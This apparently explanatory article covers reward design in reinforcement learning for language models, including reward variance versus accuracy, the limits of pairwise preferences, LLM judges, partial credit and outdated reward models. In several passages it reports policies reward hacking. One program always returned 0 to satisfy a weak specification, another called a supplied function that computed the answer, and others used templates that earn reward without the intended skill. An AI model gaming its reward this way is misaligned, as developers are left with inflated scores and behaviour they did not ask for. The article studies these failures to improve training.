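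A second theorem shows that a reward model's accuracy does not determine how quickly training works. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that orders almost every pair wrongly but raises the true reward quickly. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single very good response and lower scores to everything else. With 1,000 possible responses, it might order only 0.2% of the pairs correctly. However, the theorem guarantees only that the training time is at most proportional to 1/π(y), where π(y) is the starting probability of the good response. If the policy gives that response once in a million attempts, the guarantee is of little use, so even with a well-designed reward, the policy still needs to succeed sometimes.

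These proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, but real training estimates the gradient from samples. The second theorem also assumes that every response has a separate score, which rules out the transfer between responses that helped models in some of the earlier experiments.

### A proxy that beat the true reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could measure, so they used ArmoRM, an existing high-quality reward model, in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The pairs came partly from the policy, Pythia 2.8B after supervised training, and partly from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order.

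| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model, though perfectly accurate, raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. This may be because all five trained models had a higher variance than ArmoRM, as the table shows. But with longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy exploited the proxy's mistakes.

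After one pass, reward variance correlated with the rise in true reward at 0.83, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated with it at −0.28. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, because one of the few reward models was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The table can also help a developer decide which comparisons to buy. Taking a quarter of the pairs from UltraFeedback instead of the policy hardly changed the variance or the accuracy on the policy's responses, but raised accuracy on UltraFeedback by 10 points. Leaving out the policy's responses produced the highest accuracy of the five on UltraFeedback and the lowest on the policy's responses. A mixture made up mostly of the policy's responses therefore seems a sensible default. If the policy never succeeds at the target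 behaviour, some pairs also need to include a good response from another source, or the reward model will have no example from which to learn to recognise success when it finally appears.

In another experiment, the group trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that raised the true reward most differed between policies. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and raised its own score the most, but it did not produce the largest gain in true reward. High variance is therefore not a goal in itself, and even a model that scored responses at random would have it. The reward models had up to 8 billion parameters and the policies up to about 3 billion, so the experiments do not show how large these effects are in the biggest systems.

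### What a comparison leaves out

Collecting better pairs does not solve every problem, because a comparison records which response is better but not by how much. Suppose a model can solve mathematics problems directly or with careful checking, and can't tell in advance which problems need checking. On eight problems out of ten, both answers are right, and the direct one is worth 1.0 and the careful one 0.9 because it is longer. On the other two, the direct answer is wrong and worth 0, while the careful one is still worth 0.9. Direct answers win 80% of the comparisons, even though their average worth is 0.8, compared with 0.9 for careful answers.

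If the direct answers to the two harder problems were instead right but slightly untidy, worth 0.8, and nothing else changed, every comparison would have the same result. But direct answers would now be worth 0.96 on average and would be the better choice. No algorithm can distinguish these two cases using only comparisons, even with unlimited comparisons and a judge who never makes a mistake.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a general result of this kind. They describe a pretrained model as a fixed set of strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for each prompt. For any such model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is some objective on which the trained policy falls short of the best available policy by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.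 With 100 times as many strategies, the guaranteed worst-case factor is ten times as large. The theorem does not estimate how often developers encounter such objectives.

The result depends on the policy's limits. If the policy could distinguish the two harder problems from the rest, comparisons would be enough to teach it to answer those two carefully and the others directly. Comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another, but this matters only because a limited policy has to use one strategy for many prompts, and so has to trade a small loss on some against a large gain on others.

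Real judges disagree, and under the Bradley-Terry formula developers can infer from the extent of the disagreement how much better one response is than another. Zhao and colleagues reply that this works only if developers know exactly how disagreement depends on the difference in value. If the chance of winning is proportional to a response's value instead of to the exponential of its value, the worst-case factor grows with the number of strategies itself. Judges may also agree strongly when the difference is tiny, for example if everyone prefers the shorter of two right answers.

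To see whether this affects reasoning, the researchers chose 50 mathematics and logic questions and found two correct answers to each, one of which included backtracking to reconsider earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, simulating a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Each choice is reasonable on its own, because backtracking adds length when the answer was already right, but training on many such choices could discourage a habit that helps on harder problems. The experiment provides evidence of the preference only in a simulated annotator, and it did not test the effect on reasoning because no policy was trained on the choices.

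The remedy requires fairly little extra judging. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor if judges also give some numerical ratings, in proportion to the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. In the example with direct and careful answers, rating one direct answer to a harder problem would settle which strategy to train, whether the rating was 0 or 0.8. Judges could also declare a tie unless one response is much better, though this helps only where success is nearly all or nothing.

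### Can a judge grade what it cannot solve?

Numerical ratings are only as good as the judge, which is increasingly another language model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 14 open models and GPT-4o grade one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The judges did not see the answer key. Each model tried every problem 64 times, so the researchers could compare how well it solved problems with how well it judged answers.

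On problems of medium difficulty, judging ability rose roughly linearly with solving ability. On easy problems solving ability made little difference, and on hard ones the relation showed a threshold instead of a steady rise. As problems became harder, judges accepted correct answers less often, but their success in rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend. This pattern would appear if judges solved hard problems incorrectly themselves and then rejected correct answers that didn't match their own. Zhou and colleagues also cite Krumdick and colleagues (2025), who found that a judge's performance changed significantly depending on whether it could answer the question itself.

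This is a particular problem for behaviour that the policy rarely shows. Suppose the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge accepts half of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100,000 answers, the judge approves 50 correct ones and 9,990 wrong ones, so only about 0.5% of the answers it approves are correct. Training can still slowly favour correct answers if the judge approves wrong ones at random, because correct answers get more reward on average. But if the judge always approves the same kind of wrong answer, that kind gets more reward than correct answers do, and training will reinforce it.

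The errors also become harder to catch as the policy improves. Zhou and colleagues found that judges were far less likely to reject a wrong answer from a strong model than one from a weak model. When the model being judged was strong, GPT-4o was little better as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much. An unchanged judge that is adequate at the start of training may therefore be inadequate later.

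The opposing view is that checking is easier than solving. For example, anyone can multiply two primes to check a factorisation that would have been very hard to find. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to verify without learning to generate. The proof concerns the kind of reward used in DPO, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 in this reward requires the ratios for right and wrong responses to differ by a factor of only 2.7. If the reference model gives the right response once in a million tries, the trained model could therefore separate right from wrong perfectly and still give the right response only about three times in a million. In an experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, trained reward models were at least 98% accurate on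 new examples of checking Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked the steps of their own solutions to very difficult mathematics problems. Each agreed with human graders on a larger share of steps than it had got right. If 60% of a model's steps are right, a judge that approves every step will agree with the graders 60% of the time. The result therefore shows that the models checked their work better than a judge that approves everything, but it doesn't show that they could check it reliably.

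Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes one earlier study in which models were no better at checking answers to a set of factual questions than at answering them, and another in which models were better at generating than at verifying. A judge can check a Hamiltonian cycle by following the route, without knowing how to find one. But to check an obscure person's birthplace without looking it up, the judge needs to know the same fact that the answer required. A developer who wants to train behaviour that no available model can perform should first ask whether checking it is more like checking the route or the birthplace.

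Judges also fail for reasons other than being unable to solve the problem. In two of the cases that *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examines, the judge identified the student's key mistake but still gave too high a score. The grading was too lenient towards solutions that took a plausible route or reached the correct final answer. Breaking the judgement into parts can help. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses one judge for the final answer and four for particular kinds of faulty step. These judges agreed closely with human graders, with an overall F1 score of 0.93 out of 1, but still missed some subtle errors.

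A panel of judges is a less certain remedy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised decision model disagreed with the label on 92 items from HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. Three language models gave the same verdict as the decision model 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, but averaging the judges would not remove the rest. Combining judges works better when each is weighted by how good it is. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that its weighted combination closed an average of 14.5% of the gap between producing a right answer and picking it out, and that poor judges can outweigh good ones in a plain average.

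### Partial credit

Partial credit got several of the earlier experiments started when complete successes were too rare to learn from. But it can also stop a policy halfway, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain in a follow-up to the work on reward variance. When each response has its own score inside the softmax, training changes that score at the rate

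π(y) · [ r(y) − average reward ]

A common response with a fairly good reward can gain much faster than a rare response with an excellent one. Suppose a policy gives a fully correct response 0.1% of the time, a partly correct one 20% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. If the partly correct response gets a reward of 0.5, its score initially rises about 90 times as fast as that of the correct one. Once the partly correct response dominates, the average reward is close to 0.5 and the correct response has become even rarer.

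The next table shows how long this policy would take to be fully correct half the time if training followed the exact gradient.

| Credit for the partly correct response | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 3,000 to 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 50,000 |

Shang and colleagues prove that such a delay can be arbitrarily long. A reward model that underrates mediocre responses can therefore train a policy faster than the true reward would, which they call a beneficial error. Their experiments with verifiable rewards show that partial credit can do harm when the starting policy is noticeably more likely to produce a partly correct response than a fully correct one.

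The calculation treats partly correct and fully correct responses as unrelated. But a program that passes half its tests may need only a small change to pass them all, which is the main reason for using partial credit. Partial credit helps when learning to earn it also makes full success more likely. It should be small compared with the full reward, and developers should withdraw it once complete successes are common enough to learn from, as *RL Grokking Recipe* did.

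Partial credit can also reward the wrong kind of progress. In Tan's experiments with verified programming, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a reward of 1 for a program that compiled and provably met its specification, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and 0 otherwise. In the five tasks whose outputs he logged throughout training, the model settled on short, repeated templates, which he attributes partly to the 0.1 reward for compiling.

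The partial credit was probably a minor part of the problem. Compiling alone earned only 0.1, so the peak average reward of 0.581 on held-out tasks means that between 53% and 58% of the programs earned the full reward. The weak specifications mattered more. One packing task required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another task supplied a function that already computed the answer, and the policy learned to call it. A check that blocked changes to the specification could not prevent either exploit, because the policy had left the specification unchanged.

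Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the 2,334 tasks in a wider collection, and kept 1,149 of them. In a new run on these tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097. The curve was much less impressive, but a higher reward now required something closer to the skill he wanted to teach.

### Reward models that go out of date

Training changes which responses the policy gives, so a reward model that was accurate at the start may become less accurate as it judges responses unlike any it has seen. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this decline directly. The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, proposed changes to the way small language models are trained. Testing a proposal meant training a model, which was too expensive to do every time, so a second language model predicted the gain, and its prediction served as the reward.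 The second model's weights stayed fixed, but its prompt contained the results of 100 real experiments.

In one version the records never changed. In the other, the researchers paused several times to test some of the policy's latest proposals and added the results to the prompt. They then checked how often the reward pushed a proposal in the right direction (up if it was really better than the others in its group, down if it was worse), which guessing would do half the time.

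| Training step | Fixed records | Refreshed records |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

By step 64 the fixed version was hardly better than guessing, and by step 128 it was worse. At step 16 both versions still used the same 100 records, so the gap of 0.10 between them must come from chance or from differences between the two policies' proposals. If that gap is a rough measure of the noise, the other version's decline from 0.68 to 0.62 is well within the noise, but the fixed version's decline from 0.78 to 0.43 exceeds it.

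Because the policies had diverged, Lin and colleagues also scored one set of proposals with both the old and the new records, so that any difference would come entirely from the records. At step 96, the old records ordered 46% of pairs correctly and the new ones 61%.

One change to the optimiser's batch size shows how the decline happens. The initial records contained nothing about this change, and the reward model overrated it, predicting a reward of about +1 when the real value was about −1.5. With fixed records, the share of relevant proposals that used the change grew from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the version with refreshes, the researchers tested seven such proposals at the first refresh, and five made the model worse. The predicted reward then turned negative, and the share fell to 8%.

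Which proposals the researchers tested mattered as much as how many. They tested the ones the reward model rated highest, since training was about to reinforce those. On held-out tasks with ordinary next-token models, the average improvement was 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with 10.8 when they tested the policy's proposals at random. Random testing missed the bad optimiser change at the first refresh. It also found a different change that happened to work well on one task, and the reward model then overrated that change on other tasks.

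This reward model was given its evidence in a prompt and was never trained on preferences, so the decline may be faster or slower in RLHF. Developers can still use the same procedure there, stopping at intervals to send the current policy's highest-scoring responses to reliable judges and retraining the reward model on the results before continuing. Some methods also update the prompts or the grading criteria. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adapts the prompts to the policy, and describes an earlier system, DR Tulu, which changes its scoring rubrics during training so that they continue to distinguish between the policy's responses.

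### Reading a benchmark and a reward curve

Reward benchmarks usually measure accuracy on a fixed set of responses. Accuracy is the right measure if the reward model will only choose the best of several finished responses, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate model is always optimal for that purpose. But accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be for training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares three reward models that did about equally well at choosing among a one-billion-parameter model's responses. When that model was trained with PPO on each reward model's scores, two of the three soon led to reward hacking and worse responses.

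A more informative test would use responses from the policy the developer intends to train, and would report both accuracy and reward variance. It should also give less weight to harmless mistakes. Shang and colleagues prove that, even with exact gradients, wrong scores barely affect training when they are for responses the policy hardly ever gives. Their measures, which weight each wrong ranking by the harm it can do, usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak. However, a test weighted towards common responses provides almost no information about whether the reward model would recognise a rare behaviour that the developer wants to teach.

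The average reward during training has the same limitation. If a policy gives the desired response once in a million attempts and earns 1 each time, that response contributes only 0.000001 to the average. A rise in the average from 0.2 to 0.5 looks the same whether the desired response has become common or the policy has found another way to score, such as a template that compiles.

The average reward can also look flat when the model has improved. If the desired response becomes a thousand times more common, going from one in a million to one in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.001. With 1,000 sampled responses and rewards that typically vary by 0.5, the random error in the average is about 0.016, which would hide the improvement. A developer who cares about a particular behaviour has to count it separately, on new prompts and with a check that was not used in training.
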